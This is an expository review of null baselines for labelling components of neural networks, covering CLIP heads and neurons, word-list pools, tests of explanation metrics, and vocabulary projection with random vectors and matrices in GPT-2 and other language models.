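Gentile and colleagues found that coverage and coherence can conflict. They split each head's weight matrix into 64 output directions, called singular vectors, and described each with a few entries from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million concepts. Choosing concepts purely to reconstruct the direction, much as TextSpan does, gave close reconstructions, and so good coverage, but the lists were disjointed and can be hard to interpret. When they instead took the concepts most similar to the direction, the lists were coherent but reconstructed it poorly. A language model judged the coherence of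 the lists.

Agreement between different methods is better evidence for an individual label. For one head in layer 22, TextSpan's list begins "Serene winter wonderland", "Blossoming springtime blooms", "Crisp autumn leaves". Gentile and colleagues used the same head's weights with a different pool, and described its strongest direction with concepts that include "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For a head in layer 20 that TextSpan matched with "Image with a pair of subjects", their concepts included "two girls", "two combatants" and "comedy duos". Both methods are unlikely to have arrived at seasons and pairs by chance. However, both rely on CLIP's text encoder, so they would share any error that comes from it, and the researchers picked these examples rather than sampling from all heads.

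Basile and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, using a simple null baseline. For each of the 64 heads, they chose five sentences with TextSpan and five more using only the head's first principal component. They then measured the similarity between the two sets relative to the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool. For the letters head, the agreement was almost five standard deviations from that average. For others it was much lower, and the two sets differed substantially. So a single direction sometimes accounts for nearly all of a head's label, while other heads' roles seem to be spread over several directions. One flaw is that the score takes the absolute value of the difference, so two unusually dissimilar sets would also count as agreeing.

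Gandelsman and colleagues also retrieved the images that best matched each head's top sentence, and the images fit the text. But this check has the same weakness as the pets example, in which raters who saw only the images that made the neuron fire found "animal" as good a label as "pet".

### Removing the heads labelled as location

If a head's label is true, we should be able to use it to predict what happens when the head is removed. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds placed on backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often relies on the background and mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

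The researchers read the TextSpan lists, gave each head a role by hand, and mean-ablated all the heads labeled "geolocation" or "image-location". For comparison, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. This control randomizes which heads to remove, while the earlier baselines randomized the texts.

| Heads ablated | Worst-group accuracy, ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
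|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five sets | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Heads labelled as location | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The labelled heads beat the random sets in all three models. Ablating the labelled heads in ViT-L raised worst-group accuracy by 25.2 points, while ablating the best random set raised it by 10. In ViT-B, the best random set achieved more than half of the improvement, 6.7 points out of 11.9. Without the random baseline, one would have attributed the whole gain to the labels.

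Using the best of five random sets makes the baseline stricter than using their average would. If the labelled heads were another random set, they would score highest of the six sets one time in six, so beating the baseline in one model is weak evidence unless the margin is large. The 15-point margin in ViT-L is large, but the paper doesn't give the results of the other four random sets, so one can't compare the margin with their spread. It also doesn't give the number of heads with location labels or the layers from which the random heads came, so it is unclear how well the random sets match the labelled one.

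The results for the separate groups also provide some evidence, which can be interpreted without a random set. In ViT-L, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land, while it changed by at most one point for birds on their natural backgrounds. Removing information about the background would be expected to produce this pattern. The pattern is less clear in ViT-H, where accuracy rose by 6.1 points for waterbirds on land but fell by 7.5 points for waterbirds on water, though the background still made less difference to the result than before.

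The experiment therefore supports the broad claim that many of the heads labelled as location carry information about the background. It doesn't test whether a particular head responds to Hungary or to New England, or whether the sentence pool was necessary. Random vectors contain no words from which to assign a role, but the researchers could have used the common-word lists to pick out location heads too. If those heads had worked equally well, the carefully written sentences would have added nothing for this purpose.

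### What later work kept

Gentile and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test on ViT-L with a different random control. They gave a language model the concepts for each of the 4,096 singular vectors in the last four layers, and removed the vectors it rated as related to background or location. This raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of vectors at random lowered it to 45.1%, averaged over five runs. Removing TextSpan's location heads, by setting their outputs to zero instead of to the mean, gave 68.0%.

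Their random control is not comparable to the 57.7% of the original study, though it looks much weaker. It is an average, while the 57.7% is a maximum. Random singular vectors are also scattered over all the heads, while a random set of ten whole heads can include several location heads by luck, which would raise the baseline.

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), a later study of text-generating models, avoids that last problem. It used a method similar to TextSpan to find the attention heads that best match a list of words, such as the names of countries, and then reversed the sign of those heads' outputs. The controls were ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the chosen set and no overlap with it. In one experiment on Mistral-7B, reversing 32 heads chosen with a list of toxic words cut the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original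 on one set of prompts and to 49% on another. The medians for the random sets were 113% and 95%.

They also ran a stronger comparison, choosing the heads by projecting their outputs directly onto the vocabulary. This cut toxic responses to 71% and 68%. So on the first set of prompts, a simpler method achieved most of the advantage over random heads. The random control alone would not have revealed this, because it tests whether the choice of heads matters, not whether this particular method is needed to choose them.

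Other work builds on TextSpan's output. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applies the algorithm to several CLIP models and uses ChatGPT to name the property that each head's sentences share, after showing it five heads that the researchers had labelled by hand. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) defines a Concept Consistency Score to measure how well a head's sentences agree with the concept assigned to it. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends text labelling to vision models without a text encoder by learning a linear map from their components into CLIP's space.

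Each of these steps needs its own baseline. ChatGPT can name a shared property for almost any five sentences, especially if many of the sentences in the pool are about places. The consistency score compares texts with a concept, not with the head's outputs, so a consistent list can still be wrong. As a null baseline for both the naming and the score, one could repeatedly draw five random sentences from the pool and count how often they receive a confident name or a high score. For the linear map, one could shuffle the pairing between the two models' image vectors before fitting it and check whether the labels still make sense.

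The original study used pools of equal size, but Gentile and colleagues compared four text pools ranging from TextSpan's 3,498 sentences to ConceptNet's 1.35 million concepts. ConceptNet gave the closest reconstructions with every method and every number of concepts, which they attribute to its size and diversity. But a larger pool improves reconstruction even if its candidates are meaningless. In 768 dimensions, the typical best cosine similarity by chance is 0.13 with 3,498 isotropic random vectors and about 0.18 with 1.35 million, and the reconstruction adds up several such matches. None of the four pools is random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of ConceptNet's advantage comes from its concepts and how much from having nearly 400 times as many candidates as TextSpan.

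## Frequent-word lists as labels and as a check on generic labels

A list of frequent words can supply labels, as in CLIP-Dissect, or serve as a baseline, like the 3,498 common words that were compared with the sentences for CLIP's heads. In both cases, the advantage is that nobody picked the words with a particular network in mind. A list that supplies labels should contain every word that might describe a neuron, while a baseline should match the specialised pool it is compared with in everything except the choice of texts, above all in size.

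### Building the list

The words in the list depend on the corpus. Oikarinen and Weng took their 20,000 words from Google's counts of web text, where words like "click" and "copyright" are common although they rarely describe a picture. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) instead counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, the dataset used to train most versions of CLIP. They kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. They also removed entries so that no two have a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped any phrase whose similarity to the average of its two words exceeded the same threshold.

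Near-duplicate words in the vocabulary can make a correct label look doubtful. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts a label for an SAE latent only if the best word's similarity is more than twice that of the second-best word. Its vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a latent for blue would probably fail because all three words match it about equally well. Few latents may pass, even if many represent a clear concept.

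Any word list chosen by frequency also includes function words such as "the" and "of". These take up places in the baseline that more useful words could fill, which makes the specialised pool look better than it should. English has only a few hundred function words, so they could fill much of a 500-word list but would have little effect on a 20,000-word list.

Researchers often put a single word in a template such as "A photo of a …" before embedding it, so that it looks more like a caption. This suits nouns but not words like "snowy" or "of". Bhalla and colleagues use the template for class names. For their word list, they subtract the average embedding of the whole list from each word's embedding, and an average image embedding from each image's embedding. This reduced the average cosine similarity between two captions from about 0.3 to about zero. Subtracting the mean probably serves part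 of the template's purpose, because a template adds roughly the same component to every text and the subtraction removes whatever the texts share.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the effect of the cut-off on the final layer of an image classifier, where the correct labels are known because each neuron stands for one ImageNet class. They labelled these neurons and used a separate sentence-embedding model to measure the cosine similarity between each label and the class name.

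| Candidate pool | Average similarity to the true class name |
|---|---|
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 class names themselves | 0.97 |

The score compares the label with the correct one, not with the neuron, so a longer list doesn't raise it just by giving more chances for a lucky match. The longer lists contain better words, but these are still far from the class names, partly because many ImageNet classes are species such as the red-breasted merganser, which no common word describes well.

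Even a very long list may not put the natural label first. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) uses 98,619 words, and for a latent that responds to British currency, buildings and food, the top words are mostly names of cities. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes testing whether a list is long enough by erasing all of its concepts from the images' representations and counting how often the model's prediction stays the same. If it stays the same too often, the list lacks something the model uses. This test needs a control, because some erasure methods first rebuild the representation from words, which alters it even when there is nothing to erase.

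As a null baseline, Bhalla and colleagues also approximated CLIP's image vectors with a few entries from a list of 15,000 random Gaussian vectors, and compared the results with approximations from their 15,000-word list. The words often reproduced the original vectors no better than the random vectors did, but they preserved classification accuracy much better. The researchers conclude that CLIP's vectors contain a lot of non-semantic information, which words can't capture. Word embeddings are also likely to lie close to those of the class names, which gives words an advantage in the classification test, as it did for sentences in the study of heads. Adding the ImageNet class names to the word list raised accuracy considerably, which fits this explanation.

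### Describing CLIP's neurons with sums of texts

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, compared common words with full descriptions as labels for single neurons. A CLIP neuron's direct contribution to the image vector hardly varies between images, so they measured what later attention heads pass on from it. For an image I, this second-order effect is

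φ(I) = Σ pᵢ(I) · aₕᵢ(I) · P Wₕ w,

summed over all later heads h and image positions i. Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, aₕᵢ is the weight that head h gives to that position, w is the neuron's outgoing vector, Wₕ is the head's weight matrix, and P maps the result into the space that CLIP's images and texts share.

Each neuron's effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images and lies mostly along one direction. The researchers computed the first principal component, r, of each neuron's largest effects. Replacing every effect in a layer with a multiple of r plus a constant barely changed ImageNet accuracy.

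They then approximated r with a weighted sum of m text embeddings, r ≈ γ₁t₁ + … + γₘtₘ, using orthogonal matching pursuit. Like TextSpan, this algorithm picks one text at a time and continues with what the chosen texts leave unexplained. But it approximates a single vector, so in each round it picks the text whose embedding has the largest dot product, in absolute value, with the remainder of r. It then refits the weights of all the chosen texts to bring their weighted sum as close to r as possible. A negative weight means that the neuron pushes the image vector away from that text.

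The pools were the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 ChatGPT descriptions of the ImageNet classes, like the class-specific pool in the study of heads. The researchers replaced r with its approximation for all neurons of a layer at once, using m texts per neuron, with m from 4 to 128, and measured ImageNet accuracy. Full descriptions gave higher accuracy than single words at small m, but the difference disappeared at larger m. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy approached that of the original model.

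The gap between the pools would close at large m even if their vectors were random. ViT-B/32's shared space has 512 dimensions. In a pool of 30,000 isotropic Gaussian vectors, the best one would have a cosine of about ±0.18 with r and capture 3.4% of r's squared length. Each further vector would capture a few percent of what is left, so four vectors chosen this way would capture about 12%, and 128 would capture well over 90%. Almost any large pool should work at m = 128, so the high accuracy there is little evidence for the labels. The study compared only pools of text, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy at each m came from meaning. The descriptions' lead at small m is more informative, but ChatGPT wrote the descriptions from the names of the same classes used in the test.

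### Neurons #4 and #2914

Readers of the labels see only the top few of the 128 texts. The table shows the top four from each pool for two neurons in layer 9.

| Neuron | Descriptions (shortened) | Common words (30,000) |
|---|---|---|
| #4 | falling snowflakes; a person in extreme weather; minus a bucket on a construction site; a holiday service | "snowy", "frost", "closings", "advent" |
| #2914 | a stretch limousine; a pinstriped suit; a caricature of a celebrity promoting a brand; the folds in a Bullmastiff's neck | "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus", "cabriolet" |

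The two pools agree well for neuron #4. "Snowy" and "frost" match the snowflakes and the extreme weather, and "advent" matches the holiday service. "Closings" looks stray. An American reader might connect it with schools closing for snow, and CLIP may have learned that association from captions. But such a link is easy to invent after seeing the other words, so it isn't evidence that "closings" belongs. The full descriptions include an equally odd label, the bucket on a construction site, so they don't prevent stray labels either.

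For neuron #2914, the common words make more sense than the descriptions. "Motorhome" and "cabriolet" are vehicles, like the limousine in the descriptions, but the pinstripes, the celebrity and the Bullmastiff have no obvious connection with vehicles. "Yacht" matches none of the four descriptions, but it fits the images on which the neuron has its largest effects, which show both cars and boats. "Cirrus" seems unrelated if it means the cloud, but it is also the name of a Chrysler car and of a maker of light aircraft. A description would usually make clear which sense is meant.

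Weights can be compared only within a list. For neuron #974, both lists include races and sea animals. In the list of descriptions, races have negative weights and sea animals have positive ones, but the signs are reversed in the list of words. This is probably because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and differed between the two runs.

Shuffling the labels would test whether such agreement exceeds chance. Raters would see true pairs mixed with pairs that combine one neuron's descriptions with another neuron's words, and judge whether the two lists in each pair match. If they often found a match in the shuffled pairs, the agreement on snow would be weaker evidence.

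The algorithm naturally produces stray words because, as with TextSpan, each new text fits only the part of the direction that earlier texts left unexplained, so it need not be related to them. Gentile and colleagues address this with a variant called COMP, which adds a bonus for candidates that resemble the concepts already chosen. The lists become more coherent and still reconstruct the direction fairly well. But their coherence is no longer evidence for the label, because COMP would favour a coherent list for a random vector too. A suitable baseline would run COMP on random vectors and have the same language model rate those lists.

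### Using common-word labels to fool CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues also tested whether the common-word labels predict CLIP's mistakes. For example, to make images of dogs that CLIP would classify as deer, they selected the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched the difference between the two class names. They collected the 25 words with the most weight in those neurons' sums, had a language model describe scenes that included a dog and those words, and generated images from the descriptions. One control took the words from 100 random neurons. Another used no neurons and took the words whose embeddings best matched the difference between the class names. The table gives the number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs.

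| Picture of → classified as | Words from selected neurons | Words from random neurons | Words chosen without neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

This is better evidence for the labels than the accuracy test, since random words from the same pool would be unlikely to produce these errors. The control without neurons is the harder of the two to beat, because it already uses CLIP's text embeddings. The selected neurons beat it clearly for dogs but not for birds, where the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The result supports the words as a group, pooled over 100 neurons, and could hold even if many individual labels were wrong.

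### Labels that fit almost anything

A label can be true and still too broad to be useful. Oikarinen and Weng give the example of a bus neuron that MILAN labelled "vehicles". MILAN is an earlier method that trains a model to caption a neuron's top images. The same problem arises when a broad word matches several neurons, as "mammal" may match both a cat neuron and a dog neuron.

CLIP-Dissect counters this by comparing each word's fit to one neuron with its fit to the others in the layer. If B is the set of images on which a neuron fires most strongly, the score of word t is

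log p(t | B) − λ log p(t),

where p(t | B) is the probability, according to CLIP, that t describes the images in B, p(t) is the average of this probability over all neurons in the layer, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that "animal" has probability 0.30 for one neuron's images and 0.15 on average, while "dog" has 0.20 and 0.01. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, "animal" scores 0.7 and "dog" scores 3.0, so "dog" wins although "animal" fits the images better. In effect, the other neurons serve as a baseline for each word.

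In the final-layer test with 20,000 words, labels from this score had an average similarity of 0.53 to the true class names. Labels from a score based on ranking the images, without the correction, averaged 0.49. The two scores also differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough estimate of what the correction adds.

*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) uses a simpler check for generic labels: it counts how many different words appear in the labels of 512 neurons, and how many appear only once. A method that labels everything "animals" or "objects" would have low counts. But labels drawn at random from a dictionary would have very high counts, so high counts don't show that the labels are correct.

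### The extra-labels and missing-labels tests

A label that is too broad may go unnoticed, depending on the metric used to score it. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues test metrics by corrupting correct labels. They represent a concept as a list with a 1 for each input that contains it and a 0 for every other input. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

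In this example, a neuron fires on exactly the 10 of 1,000 inputs that contain the concept. Widening the label adds about 10 inputs without the concept, and narrowing it leaves about 5 of the 10 that contain it. In the table, recall is the share of firing inputs that have the label, and precision is the share of labelled inputs on which the neuron fires. Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which label and neuron agree. Overlap, as before, is the number of inputs that have the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one of these. The last two columns show how often the score fell for real neurons and other units, averaged over tests on vision and language models.

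| Metric | Correct label | Widened | Narrowed | Score fell when widened | Score fell when narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 99.8% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 70.4% | 23.8% |
| Overlap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 93.6% |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Recall never falls when a label gets wider, because the wider label still covers every firing input that the narrower one did. Yet researchers use recall, in effect, whenever they show raters only a neuron's top images, which is why "animal" did as well as "pet" in the earlier example. Recall is popular because it takes less work than most other metrics, which require someone to judge the remaining inputs too. The common word "photo" would have perfect recall for every neuron in a model given only photographs, so no specialised pool could beat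 the recall of a common-word baseline that contained it. The overlap score of "photo" for the neuron above would be 0.01.

Accuracy fails as a measure of how well a label fits a neuron because most concepts are rare. If the label doesn't apply and the neuron is inactive on the same 98% of inputs, accuracy is at least 98%, even if the two disagree on every other input. This matters especially for SAE latents, which are designed to fire on few inputs.

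Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics, and only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation fails if half the inputs are chosen for their high activations and the other half at random, a scheme OpenAI used for its labels of GPT-2 neurons. With 25 random inputs and a concept present in 1% of the data, the chance that at least one of them carries a false extra label is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. In a simulation of this case, the score fell in 22.6% of runs.

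The missing-labels test detects metrics that give high scores to labels that are too narrow. Neuron #2914 responds to cars and boats, so "cabriolet" covers only part of what it does. The precision of "cabriolet" would still be perfect if the neuron fired on every cabriolet. Precision is therefore a poor measure of labels for neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

Errors in real labels aren't random, so the researchers repeated the extra-labels test with true superclasses from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Recall again never fell, and correlation fell for 99.6% of neurons. Results changed for some other metrics, such as balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on firing and non-firing inputs. It never fell with random widening but fell for 64.5% of neurons with real superclasses, possibly because a superclass can contain many times as many images as the original class,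 while random widening only doubles the number.

A good metric must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passes both, yet it favours generic labels when a neuron's average activation is high. In a model that classifies birds, Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation, which does not change the differences between inputs. Their measure of how well cosine similarity separates correct labels from wrong ones fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The added constant makes the list of activations resemble a list of all 1s, which best matches a concept present in nearly every input. Correlation subtracts the mean first, so the added constant did not affect it.

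## Random vectors and random weights read through the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection takes its candidate labels from the language model's own vocabulary, so it needs no written sentences or list of common words. The obvious null baseline is to project a random vector onto the same vocabulary in place of the neuron, or a random matrix in place of the attention head.

### What the token scores measure

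A feed-forward layer adds m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … to a token's running representation x, where vᵢ is the outgoing vector of neuron i and mᵢ is its activation. The model converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Applying this step right after neuron i has added its output gives

p(w) ∝ exp(e_w·x) · exp(mᵢ e_w·vᵢ)

for a token w with output embedding e_w. As Geva and colleagues point out, the activation mᵢ varies with the input but is the same for every token, so the neuron's ranking of the tokens depends only on the fixed scores e_w·vᵢ. These are the entries of Evᵢ. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 2, and that the score is 1.5 for "coffee" and 0.1 for "tax". The neuron then multiplies the odds of "coffee" against "tax" by exp(2 × 1.4), or about 16. A negative activation, which is possible in GPT-2, reverses the ranking.

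The formula leaves out both what later layers do with the neuron's output and the layer normalisation that GPT-2 applies to the representation. To see whether normalisation matters, Geva and colleagues projected GPT-2's outgoing vectors with and without it. The two top-30 lists had an average overlap of 64.5% (shared tokens divided by tokens in either list), so about 23 or 24 of the 30 tokens stayed the same. The overlap between real and random vectors' lists was about 0%. This is expected if no small group of tokens heads both kinds of list, because two unrelated selections of 30 tokens from 50,257 would share 0.02 tokens on average.

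Such a group was possible because dot products favour long embeddings. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens GPT-2 is unlikely to generate tend to have longer output embeddings. For example, with an outgoing vector of length 1, a common token with an embedding of length 3 and a cosine of 0.15 scores 0.45, while a rare token with an embedding of length 5 and a cosine of 0.10 scores 0.50, even though the common token is closer in direction. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) describes its examples of hubs, vocabulary items that are near neighbours of many others, as junk tokens.

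One can correct for this by comparing each token's score with the scores it gets from matched random vectors. If the real outgoing vectors have mean μ and covariance Σ, the corrected score is

z_w = e_w·(v − μ) / √(e_wᵀ Σ e_w),

the number of standard deviations by which w scores higher than chance. For isotropic vectors with mean 0, this gives the same ranking as the cosine. The uncorrected score is still the right one for predicting the neuron's direct effect on the next token. The corrected score is better for finding the tokens that set this neuron apart from others.

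### Real and random vectors read by graduate students

Geva and colleagues studied two models, WikiLM and GPT-2. WikiLM has 16 layers and a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. Earlier researchers had trained it on Wikipedia articles. The version of GPT-2 used in the study has 12 layers and splits rarer words into pieces. The team sampled ten outgoing vectors from each layer and compared them with ten random vectors that had the same mean and standard deviation.

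The annotators classified each group of four or more related tokens in a top-30 list as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs), with names as a third class for WikiLM. They spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector. The main result is the share of top tokens that belonged to a group.

| Vectors | Number | Tokens in a group | Groups per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLM, real | 160 | 55.1% | 1.5 |
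| WikiLM, random | 10 | 22.7% | about 0.5 |
| GPT-2, real | 120 | 37% | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, random | 10 | 16% | about 0.5 |

Real vectors have more than twice as many grouped tokens as random ones in both models, so the lists contain information about the neurons. But if real vectors produce chance groups as often as random ones do, chance accounts for about 40% of the grouped tokens in either model. Geva and colleagues think their figures underestimate the number of concepts, because a pattern such as "villages in Europe near rivers" is easy to miss. That may be so, but annotators also see patterns that aren't real, as they did with the random vectors.

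### Where the chance groups came from

None of the groups in WikiLM's random vectors was semantic or syntactic, so all of them must have been names. Geva and colleagues had added that class because names make up a large part of WikiLM's vocabulary. A rule of four tokens out of 30 means very different things for large and small categories. If the top tokens were independent draws from the vocabulary, the binomial distribution would give these chances of a group:

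| Category's share of the vocabulary | Expected tokens among 30 | Chance of at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.02% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 6% |
| 10% | 3 | 35% |
| 30% | 9 | 99% |

Four mammals would be strong evidence of a pattern, while four names might be no evidence at all.

Independent draws don't fully explain these results, though. The ten random WikiLM lists contained 300 tokens, of which 68 were names in about five groups, or roughly 14 per group. Independent draws would have spread the names evenly over the lists. Large groups in only some lists suggest that similar names have similar embeddings and rank near the top together, as "anchor, harbour, sailor" did in the invented example. The annotators may also have counted names only when the names had something in common, such as a nationality.

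In GPT-2, semantic groups contained 24.9% of the real vectors' top tokens and 4% of the random vectors'. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 12% in both cases for the other groups, which are based on grammar or word form. So the real vectors did better than chance only in semantic groups. Based on this experiment, a label like "food and drink" for a GPT-2 neuron deserves much more trust than "plural nouns" or "words starting with dis-". Some grammatical labels may still be correct, but the list of tokens isn't enough to tell which.

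Ten random vectors are too few for a precise comparison. The tokens in a list are not independent, so the sample size is closer to 10 than to 300. Even if none of ten WikiLM vectors has a semantic group, the true rate among random vectors could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). The comparison is even weaker for single layers. In some GPT-2 layers, only about 20% of the real vectors' tokens belonged to a group, and ten vectors on each side are too few to distinguish that from 16%.

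The study doesn't state whether the annotators knew which lists came from random vectors. Their printed instructions were to find repetitive patterns, with no mention of random lists. Annotators who knew might have searched those lists less carefully, which would make the baseline too low. Mixing real and random lists in equal numbers, in random order, would have removed this doubt with little extra work. The rule of four may also have been hard to apply consistently. In the completed example that accompanies the instructions, 24 of a vector's 30 words form a convincing group about positions and directions, including "front", "rear" and "aft", but the example also counts a "naming" group of only three words ("Name", "surname" and "name").

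### Lists that look meaningful because of stopwords

Geva and colleagues also projected the output of whole feed-forward layers, which is the sum of all the neurons' contributions for a particular input. In GPT-2, 46% of the top tokens belonged to a group, more than for single neurons and more than the 16% for random vectors. But stopwords and punctuation accounted for 34.2 percentage points of this, and without them the share was 11.8%, below the random baseline. In WikiLM, excluding them lowered the share from 39.4% to 19.7%, also below its random baseline. For single neurons, excluding stopwords made almost no difference.

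The likely cause is a small set of neurons, 1.7% of those in GPT-2, that promote very common or very unlikely tokens unusually strongly. When active, they can dominate the layer's summed output. The stopword label is then accurate, since the output does favour stopwords, but it also fits many other layers and inputs.

A random-vector baseline can't detect this problem, because random vectors have no particular tendency towards stopwords, so any layer that favours stopwords will beat the baseline. Comparison with other real components exposes generic labels, as in CLIP-Dissect's correction for words that fit every neuron in a layer. Both comparisons are needed, because the first shows how many groups arise by chance and the second shows whether a group is specific to the neuron or layer under study.

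### Measuring how far the top tokens stand out

A list of top tokens doesn't show how far their scores lie above the rest. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, an informal post on SAE latents in GPT-2, describes a latent's token scores as typically following a roughly normal distribution with a few outliers, which are often related words. For a random vector and embeddings of equal length, the highest-scoring of 50,257 tokens typically lies about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. Tokens at eight or ten standard deviations would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, even if a reader saw no connection between them.

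Kurtosis summarises this in one number, the average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if a few tokens have extreme scores. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) computed it for neurons that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of neurons randomly sampled from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% of those in OLMo-7B. The sampled neurons were real, so this doesn't show what kurtosis a random vector would have. The comparison may also be partly circular, because the concept neurons are known for their coherent token lists.

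Their evidence from training is closer to a random-weights baseline, since a network starts with random weights. In OLMo-2, a newer model with public checkpoints, kurtosis rose sharply early in training and was concentrated in the middle and final layers, so the heavy tails must be learned.

A kurtosis above 3 still doesn't have to mean anything about a particular neuron. If embeddings vary in length, an isotropic random vector has an expected kurtosis of approximately

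3 × (average of ‖e_w‖⁴) / (average of ‖e_w‖²)².

If half of the embeddings have length 1 and half have length 2, this is already 4.1. Projecting random vectors onto each model's actual vocabulary would give the right reference value for that model.

Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, which uses kurtosis to split a neuron into several labelled directions. It rotates the neuron's weight vector to raise its kurtosis while keeping it close to the original, then masks the tokens it has found and repeats the search, 50 times per vector. They also mask "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in the model's training data, because the search tends to find these tokens' extreme embedding lengths whatever the neuron does. A search this flexible would probably find high-kurtosis directions near a random vector too, so high kurtosis in its results is not in itself evidence about the neuron.

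The researchers therefore tested the labels on new text. A language model wrote 40 examples that fit a label and 40 that did not, and the label passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the fitting examples, at the 5% level. Across two models and four layers, 46% to 71% of ROTATE's labels passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The baseline rate is well above the 5% expected from the significance level, perhaps because examples about any definite topic differ from the neutral ones in ways that affect many neurons. On Gemma-2, labels from plain vocabulary projection, which repeatedly takes the top tokens and masks them, performed at or below chance. This test used the weights that control when a neuron fires, so it doesn't contradict Geva and colleagues' result for outgoing vectors, but it limits how far one can extend vocabulary projection beyond the first few tokens.

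### Random matrices in place of attention heads

A neuron has one list of tokens, but an attention head has a list for each token it might read. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, compute all of these lists from the head's weights. If W is the head's value-output matrix, which turns what the head reads into what it writes, and E_in contains the input embeddings, then

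M = E_in W Eᵀ

has a row for each token read and a column for each token promoted. For GPT-2's vocabulary, M has about 2.5 billion entries. In most models, the researchers first pass the input embeddings through the first feed-forward layer, which brings them closer to what later heads receive.

Their method, MAPS, checks whether M contains a known relation R, such as country to capital. They collect pairs (s, t), like France and Paris, and compute the share for which t is among the k highest entries in the row for s:

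φ_R(M) = (pairs with t in the top k of row s) / (all pairs).

For most relations, k is 10 in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and the two Pythia models, and 25 in the two Llama-3.1 models, whose vocabulary is larger. A head that scores at least 15% on a relation is labeled with that relation.

Elhelo and Geva were concerned that heads could reach the 15% threshold, which sounds low, through similarity between token embeddings alone. They therefore replaced every head with a random matrix of the same shape as W, drawing its entries from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of that layer's real matrices. They left the embeddings unchanged, so any relation found in a random head would have to come from the embeddings.

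In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 passed, as did 250 of the 1,200 real heads. If real heads without a relation pass as often as random matrices, about 5 of the 250 labels, or 2%, would be false. This estimate accounts for the number of relations tried, because each random matrix had the same 18 chances to pass as each real head. Elhelo and Geva note that lower thresholds would also have separated real heads from random matrices. They chose 15% so that a labelled head would cover a substantial part of the relation.

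The five random matrices that passed may have done so because some relations have very few possible answers. Random rankings would practically never pass on GPT-2's 43 country–capital pairs, where a head needs at least seven hits and each pair would be a hit with a probability of 10 in 50,257. But the 238 word-to-first-letter pairs have at most 26 targets, so a head that promoted the same ten letters for every input would score about 38% if all letters were equally common. Many nouns likewise share the pronoun "they". A random matrix could promote the same tokens for most inputs if input embeddings share a mean direction, which makes its rows similar to each other, and it would pass if those tokens happened to include a cluster of letters or pronouns.

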